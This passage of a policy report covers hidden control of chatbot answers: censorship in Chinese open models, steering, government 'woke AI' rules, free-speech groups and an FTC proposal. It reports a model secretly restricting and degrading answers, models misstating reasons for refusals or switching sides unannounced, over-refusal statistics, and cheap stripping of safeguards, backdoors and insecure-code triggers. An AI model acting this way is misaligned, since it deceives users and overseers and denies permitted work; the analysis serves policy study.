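These models are hard to count because anyone can copy a model, alter it and rename it. Hugging Face has listed 285 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-R1, but people make such versions for many reasons. R1 1776's page showed 57,030 downloads in one month and 11 further fine-tuned versions. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since one person may download it several times and one company may serve thousands of people from a single copy.

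Censorship can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an experiment in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed. The new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

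CTGT compared the models on 152 questions about China, each paired with a similar question that didn't mention it. The experiment covered only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT had designed the new model for financial work, so its training examples may have contained little about politics. The company also has an interest in the subject because it sells custom models, though it says these don't use Chinese models.

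### Why American companies use Chinese models anyway

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported that American companies were increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen said these models made up 41% of downloads on the leading open-model site over the previous year (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

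Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 each in computing and serving costs. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither company had paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on American servers.

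The reasons are mostly practical. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's explanation that the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They also concluded that American developers had no open alternative with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. A model's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square hardly matters to a company that uses it to summarise customer complaints. Like Lambert, the companies value being able to modify the weights, but there is little sign that they share his concern about trust.

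When a company builds a product on an open model, its customers don't necessarily gain any control. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Cursor's users had no more say over the weights than Claude's users do. The chairmen recommended a standard for recording where a model comes from, along with a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work.

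### Steering in the user's hands

People who have a model's weights can also steer it themselves, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment. Open-model developers can therefore distrust steering by Anthropic and still enjoy experimenting with it on their own machines. The formula is the same, but the user chooses the direction and strength and can turn the steering off.

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tried to make this kind of control usable for people with no technical training. The researchers, from Google and the University of Toronto, built steering vectors for everyday preferences, such as budget or luxury, and tested them on five open models. They then had 14 people try three chatbots. One had a slider for the steering strength. Another showed pairs of answers and worked out a setting from the ones the user preferred. The third adjusted itself during the conversation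 and displayed its current setting, using this rule:

new setting = old setting + scaling × (dissatisfaction × direction)

Suppose the luxury setting starts at 0 and the scaling is 1. A user complains that a restaurant is too expensive, and the software estimates dissatisfaction at 0.6. The direction is −1, toward budget, so the setting becomes −0.6 and the next suggestions should be cheaper.

The steered chatbots matched people's preferences better than one that relied on prompts alone. Participants disagreed about which design was best, partly because some cared more about control or transparency and others about ease of use. The study had only 14 participants and covered subjects like gifts and restaurants, so it shows that the idea can work but not how well it would work on contentious subjects.

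Like Fable 5, the self-adjusting chatbot uses software to decide, from what the user writes, whether to change the model's behaviour. But the chatbot does so to serve the user's own preferences and displays the result, while Fable's limits worked against what the user had asked for and stayed hidden. Steering can still have off-target effects when the user controls it, and a user is less likely than a company to have tested for them.

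### The risks of giving everyone the weights

People who can remove a model's political restrictions can also remove its protections against serious harm. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tests that asked it to work through developing software exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI left the model's built-in safeguards in place, so the results are a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

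According to the House chairmen cited in Bot Mutiny, removing the safeguards from a newer model by the same company cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also said an American AI developer had found that this model could build complete cyber exploits at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. A developer that discovers such a danger in a closed model can add a filter or withdraw the model, but no developer can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

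The chairmen also cite public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The reports are evidence that criminals use open models, but not that a closed model would have stopped the attack. Albergotti concludes more broadly that if people can easily strip out censorship, they can strip out other guardrails too, and that regulators should plan for it. Lambert's essay doesn't explain how an open ecosystem would deal with this. He claims that such an ecosystem would be safer because concentrated power is dangerous, but he would have to weigh that danger against the danger of widely available weapons expertise.

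Downloading the weights also doesn't reveal what training put into them, because the file contains billions of numbers and no list of rules. Researchers can look for recognisable features, but, as with Claude 3 Sonnet, these explain only part of a model's activations. Tests can miss things too. Bot Mutiny notes that the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tested only ordinary coding requests would have missed this. The finding doesn't show that anyone intended the code to be less secure, since political training could have had an unplanned effect on it.

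An article in Just Security is more optimistic about testing, arguing that evaluators can measure hidden backdoors and ideological alignment, and that open and closed models should meet the same standards. Testing probably works for behaviour that evaluators think to look for, but a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase could pass an ordinary test. Albergotti points out that there has never been solid evidence that Chinese models contain backdoors for stealing data. Open weights make it easier to keep looking, because researchers can test a fixed copy for as long as they like without the developer's permission.

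## What civil-liberties and free-speech groups object to

Most people use chatbots that run on a company's servers, where they can't inspect or change the weights. American civil-liberties and free-speech groups have objected to hidden control of these chatbots, especially by the government, but none appears to have taken a position on activation steering by name. Two conservative publications use the word "steering", but they mean training, ranking and other ways of shaping answers.

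The groups' objections are relevant to the suspicion because they concern who may decide what a chatbot says, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used a steering vector to control what it says.

### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that sets two conditions for the language models federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers.

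The neutrality condition exempts judgments that users can see, so it is partly a rule about secrecy. A hidden steering vector that favoured one party would break it, while a vendor can meet it by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. But the order also bans manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and it defines DEI to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor whose model uses those concepts can't be sure that disclosure is enough. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor has failed to fix a violation, the vendor pays to remove the model.

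White House budget director Russell Vought issued the detailed instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on 11 December 2025. They set two levels of disclosure.

| When it applies | What the agency asks the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Every purchase of a language model | The acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for users; a way to report answers that break the two principles |
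| When the agency wants more, for example for a chatbot that serves the public | System prompts; the kinds of output that filters restrict; training steps that affect accuracy; bias tests and their methods; changes made to satisfy foreign governments; controls added by a reseller |

Under the guidance, agencies should normally avoid asking for model weights. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) pointed out that companies could lose federal contracts if officials think their models break the rules.

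Vought's examples include prompts, filters and fine-tuning but not activation steering. The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency could still ask about steering. It might also learn about steering from the basic documents. For example, a federal buyer who read Fable 5's system card would have learned of the hidden limits, though not which answers they affected.

### Pressure through government contracts

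The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, called the order "a blatant attempt to censor the development of LLMs". EFF accepts that the government may choose to buy only services that reflect its own views, but argues that it may not use its buying power to change what everyone else can get. EFF expects companies seeking federal contracts to add features or biases they would otherwise leave out, and expects those changes to reach ordinary users.

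EFF made this prediction soon after the order and gave no example of a company that had changed its public model. The prediction depends on companies finding it easier to sell one model to everybody than to maintain two. A former senior government AI official quoted in Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) thought companies might instead offer one version to agencies and another to the public. That would be technically easy, since a developer can add a system prompt or a steering vector to one customer's requests.

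EFF also argues that the order will make models less accurate, because it discourages companies from correcting biases that models learn from their data. For example, more than 90% of the judges in one image generator's pictures were men, although women make up 34% of American judges. Correcting that bias would make the pictures more accurate. But a correction can also make pictures false, as it did with the altered Founding Fathers. Whether a correction helps depends on how well the developer targets it. Anthropic's experiment with a "Gender bias awareness" feature raised the measured gender bias, which suggests that targeting a correction well can be difficult.

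The Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy group, objected that neutrality is impossible to achieve and too vague to apply, which would let officials use the rule as a weapon, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, similarly told Government Executive that the ambiguity gives the administration the power to decide which outputs are acceptable.

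Vought's guidance only partly answers this. It tells agencies which documents to request and suggests tests that compare a model's answers to paired political questions. It doesn't set a passing score or explain how to decide whether an answer on a disputed subject is neutral.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) warned about the AI Action Plan, a White House strategy released the same day as the order. Cody Venzke, the ACLU's senior policy counsel, said the plan could end up "censoring how AI can talk about race, gender, climate, or inequality". The plan recommends removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks. Companies don't have to follow that guide, so any effect on chatbots would be indirect.

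### FIRE's defence of design choices

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) treats the design of a model as speech. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* compares the engineers who build a chatbot, and the people who prompt it, to writers, directors and journalists. If designing a model is speech, an official who presses a company to change its chatbot's answers is censoring the company.

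FIRE's main example is a letter that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent to OpenAI in July 2025. ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer "objectively" wrong and threatened to investigate the company for misleading consumers. FIRE saw this as an attempt to turn a political opinion into grounds for a fraud case. It also found the letter ironic, because Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a lawsuit that accused the Biden administration of informally pressing social media companies to remove posts. Bailey didn't sue OpenAI. FIRE has little doubt that the letter pressured the company, but it offers no evidence that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers in response.

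To expose such pressure, FIRE proposes the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications about content moderation with chatbot companies and similar services. The act wouldn't have applied to Bailey, who was a state official, so FIRE also wants states to pass their own laws.

The argument about design reached the courts in 2026. According to EFF, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its technology to spy on Americans. The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, then declared the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Cato Institute's *Anthropic v. Department of War* describes a brief in which Cato, a libertarian research group, joined FIRE, EFF and two other organisations to argue that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology also supported the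 company, but their brief dealt with mass surveillance and retaliation. The court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Watchdog Group Files Brief Slamming Federal Actions Against Anthropic* (2026).

EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) defends Anthropic against the Pentagon. It is dated 17 June, a week after Anthropic gave up Fable 5's hidden limits, and does not defend those limits. It does count "the safeguards for Claude" among the protected choices. If courts accept this, the government may find it harder to stop a company from restricting its own model, whether or not users can see the restriction. But a right to design a model freely doesn't obviously include a right to mislead customers about it. EFF also accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may justify some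 regulation, provided the rules are "rational and evenhanded".

FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans in which 92% thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when they regulate AI, and 60% thought it very or extremely important. In the same poll, 72% were at least somewhat concerned that laws restricting AI-generated content could suppress criticism of elected officials, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. The Dartmouth Polarization Research Lab conducted the poll from 20 to 27 January 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points.

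The 92% figure is less impressive than it looks, since few people would call free speech unimportant when asked directly. Respondents were as likely to worry about the everyday use of AI as about suppressed criticism (72% each). The poll is good evidence that many Americans distrust government control of AI speech. FIRE reported no results on whether they fear hidden control by companies, so the published results don't show which of the two worries them more.

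### Lawful but controversial requests

Some free-speech groups have also measured what chatbots refuse to write. The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, gave 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models between 26 August and 10 September 2025. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), who led the project, chose subjects such as transgender athletes, reparations for slavery, Taiwan and the origin of COVID-19, and included opposing positions. They asked for the arguments behind a view in 24 requests and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

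| Model (developer) | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | Developer's result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
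| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

The percentages are the share of requests each model fulfilled. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and all their refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China. Most of the American models' reluctance was about writing posts. Claude explained every position but refused 42% of the requests to promote one. A user might call those refusals censorship, even if the developer says they are meant to avoid mass-producing propaganda.

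The three developers tested in 2024 had all become more permissive, although the 2024 test used fewer prompts. The companies would probably not have dropped so many of the earlier refusals if safety had required them. But the researchers submitted each request only once and chose the subjects themselves, so small differences between models mean little.

The test measured whether a model would write what a user asked for, but a model that does so can still be slanted. In May 2025, Grok raised claims about South Africa when nobody had asked for them.

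In a companion chapter to the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for something a count of refusals would miss. They took 50 headlines from 30 news sources popular in the United States and had AI models turn them into 264 opinion questions. Then they asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and to write a social media post for each side.

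The models never refused, but when the researchers asked for posts on the "no" side, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote one for the "yes" side 22% of the time. Gemini did this 3% of the time and Grok 6%. One question was whether the government should preserve $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. Asked to argue against the funding, DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture" without telling the user that it had switched sides.

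Switching sides is probably closer to what suspicious users fear than an open refusal is, though users would usually notice getting the opposite of what they asked for. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues infer that company design choices matter, because they think the models' training data are unlikely to differ much. That inference is weak, since no developer in their study had meaningfully disclosed its data. Some switches may also have been ordinary failures to follow an odd instruction. Both models often would not argue that event organisers should care less about safety, which is hardly a partisan issue. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. The 22% is therefore approximate, but the gap between models is large enough to take seriously.

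### Criticism of repressive governments

The Oversight Board is an independent body, funded through a trust Meta set up, that reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. In March 2026 it tested whether chatbots reflect laws against criticising governments. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) compares five countries that enforce such laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

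The Board used seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place. It sent every request five times to each of ten models, for a planned total of 14,000, and received 13,524 usable responses. All requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. The Board queried the underlying models directly and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the results may differ from what people see in an app.

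When the Board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The difference was much larger in some models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
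| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The individual rates are less certain than the overall pattern. The Board reports that Gemini 3 Flash never refused these requests, but its breakdown for Taiwan lists a 25% refusal rate for that model. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27, after accounting for differences between models, places and targets.

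Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were also unreliable. It refused to write four of five flyers against Turkey's president, and one refusal included the claim that its rule against such material "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

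The effect didn't extend to every kind of request. The models refused to give political opinions 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused more than 90% of requests for material that justified or satirised violence. When they did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations or reasoning, compared with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive countries.

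Concern for the user's safety may therefore explain some of the refusals. The flyer request began with the statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and a person who hands out flyers against the king in Thailand can go to prison. The Board interprets the results as evidence that repressive laws affect users in free countries, such as a demonstrator in Brisbane, but the request could also mean that the flyer was for use in Thailand. The limerick requests don't have this ambiguity, and the models refused them less often. A request that placed the protest in Brisbane would test the Board's interpretation better.

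The Board can't tell whether the pattern came from training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that makes an accidental cause plausible. When researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China isn't generally considered one, but when they asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found that governments' influence over training text can carry over into models, but found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots this way. Chinese models differ because China's content rules apply to them directly.

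The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive about their models' output and their policies for responding. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer. A company could do this fairly easily for a filter or a rule it had written. If a model had learned to be cautious from its training data, the company might not know there was anything to report, so the Board also asks developers to look for such effects.

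### Conservative critics of the companies

Conservative critics worry more about AI companies' own politics. The America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, argues in *AI Transparency* that the public can't see the choices that shape a chatbot's answers. It cites a study in which 23 of 24 models leaned left on political questionnaires. The exception was a model its developer had trained to lean right.

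The institute acknowledges that a slant can come from training data or human ratings without anyone intending it. Its evidence of deliberate bias is weaker. In April 2025 the investor Paul Graham suggested that OpenAI bias ChatGPT toward "better policies", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". The reply reads like a joke, and the institute gives no evidence that OpenAI acted on the suggestion.

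Google changed its image generator's outputs for social reasons without explaining the change to users. People noticed because the images contained obvious historical errors, but the institute argues that they would have no similar way to spot changes in answers to disputed policy questions. It wants Congress to require the largest developers to publish their models' intended values, their rules for different subjects, the results of neutrality tests and the later modifications that shape answers. Companies, rather than the government, would still set "the ideological dial", but the public could see the setting. Customers could then switch to another model, and courts could use the documents in lawsuits.

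Such a law would need careful wording to cover activation steering. The institute's list includes "post-training modifications", but engineers normally use "post-training" for the later stages of training, so a company could argue that a vector it adds while the model is running doesn't count. The institute also admits that the documents some companies already publish aren't detailed enough to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

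The Patriot Post's *Invisible Steering*, published on 11 May 2026, a month before the Fable 5 dispute, argues that AI can suppress ideas less visibly than social media did. People can see that a platform has removed a post, but an AI system can leave out a source or reframe an argument without any sign that it has done so. The essay also criticises a conservative favourite, Elon Musk's AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, for giving one company the power that Wikipedia spreads among thousands of contributors.

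The Patriot Post was right that people can miss this kind of influence, as the Fable 5 dispute soon showed. Its evidence on political opinion is weaker. It cites studies that found a left-leaning slant but accepts that such a slant can develop without anyone intending or noticing it. It calls on legislators to consider whether free-speech protections should cover private algorithms and whether companies should have to allow independent audits of their systems.

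### Company or state

The groups agree that someone could secretly shape what chatbots say, but they disagree about who is most likely to do it. Their suspicions largely determine who they want to be more transparent.

| Group | Main threat to speech | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | Government, through contracts and retaliation | Limits on government pressure; safeguards against agencies buying biased AI |
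| FIRE | Government, through laws and informal pressure | Officials disclose their contacts with AI companies |
| Oversight Board | Repressive laws whose effects spread through companies' models | Companies disclose government requests and notify users |
| America First Policy Institute | Companies with hidden political values | Congress requires companies to publish their design choices |
| The Patriot Post | Companies, sometimes working with officials | Companies open their systems to independent audit |

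FIRE and The Patriot Post both use *Murthy v. Missouri* as a warning. FIRE concludes that officials shouldn't be able to pressure technology companies in private, while The Patriot Post concludes that companies can suppress speech on a large scale without violating the First Amendment, which restrains only the government. The Supreme Court rejected the case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had acted unlawfully.

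Mandatory disclosure is the hardest point to reconcile. If a model's design is speech, as FIRE and EFF argue, then a law that makes a company explain that design compels speech. American courts often allow governments to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, but a description of a model's political values is harder to treat as a plain fact. An official who dislikes the description could also use it to choose whom to investigate. The America First Policy Institute would answer that disclosure is the mildest remedy because it leaves the company free to keep its values. FIRE avoids the problem by requiring disclosure from officials instead, but its proposal would not reveal when a company slants its model's answers on its own initiative.

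Neither kind of disclosure would have helped much in the cases that caused the most anger. FIRE's act wouldn't have exposed Fable 5's hidden limits, since there is no sign that officials had asked for them. The institute's rule would have required Anthropic to publish a policy it published anyway. Documents written in advance couldn't have revealed that someone changed Grok's prompt overnight. The Oversight Board's proposed notice goes further because it would appear with the answer, but users would still need some way to check that the company was sending it honestly.

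## How US regulators have taken up undisclosed steering

On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed treating some undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception. Companies could still design their models as they liked, but they would have to tell users clearly when a model pursues a goal that users wouldn't expect.

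The FTC made the proposal to carry out a presidential order from December 2025, which was mainly about state AI laws. However, the timing makes it look like a response to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three weeks earlier with a hidden limit on some answers.

### The order and the proposal

President Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It gave the FTC 90 days to explain how federal law affects state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026). The order singled out Colorado's AI Act, saying it could "force AI models to produce false results", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

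The FTC published its draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) nearly four months late. The draft appeared in the government's official journal on 7 July, and the public had until 31 July to comment. The FTC (2026) reported a vote of 2–0, on a commission that has five seats by law. Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

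*Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement, which is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. Section 5 of the FTC Act is binding and already bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The statement would tell companies how the FTC plans to apply that ban to AI, but the FTC could sue a company for deception without it.

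### What the FTC means by steering

The FTC uses "steering" for intentional design choices that push a system's output toward a goal the user didn't request and wouldn't expect. Its main example, which Arnold & Porter quotes, is a company "training a model surreptitiously to produce ideologically motivated distortions". *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, Reuters, 2026) also describes a warning about training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers.

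Activation steering and hidden system prompts would presumably also count, because the FTC's test depends on what users expect, not on the engineering method. A company could therefore face an accusation of steering even if it never edited a model's activations.

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes because of technical limitations. A hallucination isn't deceptive by itself, but a company can deceive customers about how often its model hallucinates.

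Some political slants fit neither category because they are side effects of edits made for another purpose. In the *SteeringSafety* experiments, edits meant to make models contradict their sources less often also shifted the political views in their output. The FTC's focus on intentional design suggests that it would not pursue a developer who sold such a model without knowing about the slant. A developer who measured the slant and still advertised the model as neutral would be in a much weaker position.

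### The three-part test

The FTC set out its test for deception in 1983. A company deceives consumers if:

1. it makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice,
2. this is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and
3. the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains in its comment that the FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was fooled. The company's motive doesn't matter either. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, supports this principle in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* because it prevents a company from excusing deception as good politics or legal caution.

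The test is fairly easy to apply to a specific claim. The FTC has acted against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer, and against companies that exaggerated the accuracy of facial recognition and weapons scanners. To apply the test to steering, the FTC first has to identify a promise that steering would break.

The FTC argues that AI companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", to aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) reproduces some of the marketing the FTC relies on. OpenAI wrote that it was working to make AI "more useful and reliable", Anthropic compared talking to Claude with talking to "a brilliant friend", and xAI called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion".

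The FTC considers such promises material because people use them to choose a system. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the agency's concern that customers might pay for a service that doesn't behave as advertised, or rely on one that gives worse answers because of the developer's "hidden agenda".

### What consumers expect

The FTC offers little evidence about consumers. It says people accept AI answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues, of the technology policy group TechFreedom, trace this figure to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. People might skip the check because they are busy or lazy.

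Sayyed adds that relying on an answer differs from expecting a particular design. Someone might trust a chatbot and still expect its developer to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several goals at once and that consumers often expect this. It also admits that the exact line between acceptable design and bias "may be difficult to draw".

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, jointly filed the most detailed opposition, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They point out that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data. They also find a contradiction in its examples, since xAI advertises "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic advertises a model trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who chose between these promises would already know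 that developers have different aims.

Many of the slogans may also be puffery, the legal term for vague boasting that ordinary consumers don't take literally. Szóka and colleagues recall a 2004 petition that asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news.

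They contrast this with a case against Agora Financial, the publisher of a diabetes book. A court refused to judge the book's medical theories but accepted two complaints about its advertising. Agora had claimed that the book's treatment had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it was entirely about diet. Agora had also called the treatment scientifically proven without any evidence of testing.

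Some statements by AI companies are just as easy to check. In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while serving users. Nobody has shown this to be false. If it were, the FTC could use Anthropic's own records to prove it, which would make a much simpler case than one about the meaning of "truth-seeking".

### The disclosure that would cure a violation

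Under the proposal, a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them that its system puts certain goals ahead of theirs. Arnold & Porter explains that a sentence "buried in terms of service" or a single notice that later marketing contradicts may not be enough. The notice must be more "persistent and prominent" the further the company departs from what users expect.

The FTC doesn't give sample wording or say how often the notice should appear. Arnold & Porter can't tell, for example, whether it would be enough for a company to state that its answers comply with anti-discrimination law.

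Szóka and colleagues object most strongly to the content of the notice, which would have to dispel the idea that the system aims to give the best possible answer. A developer that adds a safety rule or corrects for bias usually believes the change improves the answers, so the notice would force it to disparage its own product. The notice would also go beyond the plain facts that courts usually let the government make companies disclose, because political bias in AI is controversial.

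Sayyed would solve this by limiting the duty to factual descriptions of a system's goals and limits. A company can report that an older model answered a request without conceding anything, but saying that its model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would mean admitting to something many developers would consider untrue.

### Three cases

The FTC has not brought a case on this theory, so the results below are predictions.

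| Case | Does it mislead a reasonable user? | Is it material? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed safety refusal | No, because the user knows about it | Possibly | No deception |
| Undisclosed political slant | Yes, if the company promised accuracy or neutrality | Probably, but the FTC may have to prove it | The FTC's main target, but hard to prove |
| Hidden reduction in answer quality | Yes, if the company sold the model at full strength | Very likely for the customers affected | The strongest case of the three |

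A model that openly declines to write malware doesn't mislead users. The proposal goes further and exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, along with limits for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be good policy but sees no basis for them in deception law. A secret safety rule interferes with a user's request just as a secret political rule does, so he wants the FTC to treat both alike or show evidence that consumers expect only one.

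If a company advertised neutral answers and then added a steering vector that favoured one party on immigration, the deception would be clear to anyone who knew about the vector. Outsiders would see only slanted answers, which could also come from training data. The FTC would have to show that the company chose the slant, and Sayyed thinks the agency should also have to prove materiality when the distortion affects only some answers on contested subjects. An internal document ordering the change would be the best evidence, because it would let the FTC prove the deception without ruling on which view of immigration is correct.

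Fable 5's hidden limits are the obvious example of reduced quality, because Anthropic was selling access to its best public model. Engineers could judge the limits by running the same tasks with them on and off, without having to settle a political question.

Anthropic could answer that it had published the policy, though it did so only in the system card, which is probably closer to fine print than to a prominent notice. It could also argue that a limit on about 0.03% of traffic was immaterial to most customers, but that argument would be weaker against an AI developer who had bought access for the kind of work the limit covered. Its safety reasons wouldn't help much, because motive is irrelevant and the cybersecurity exemption doesn't obviously extend to AI research. The FTC isn't known to have opened a case, and Anthropic soon ended the secrecy.

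Even opponents of the proposal accept that cases like this may be deceptive. The three groups say a company may break ordinary deception law if it secretly builds a product to work differently from its description. Szóka and colleagues say an AI service may deceive users if a hidden financial interest shapes its product advice.

They otherwise expect competition to solve the problem, because users can put the same question to several services and compare the answers. This works reasonably well for an obvious slant but badly for a hidden limit, since a deliberately weakened answer on a hard task looks much like an ordinary failure. Sayyed similarly notes that having alternatives isn't enough if a practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect.

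### The argument against Colorado's law

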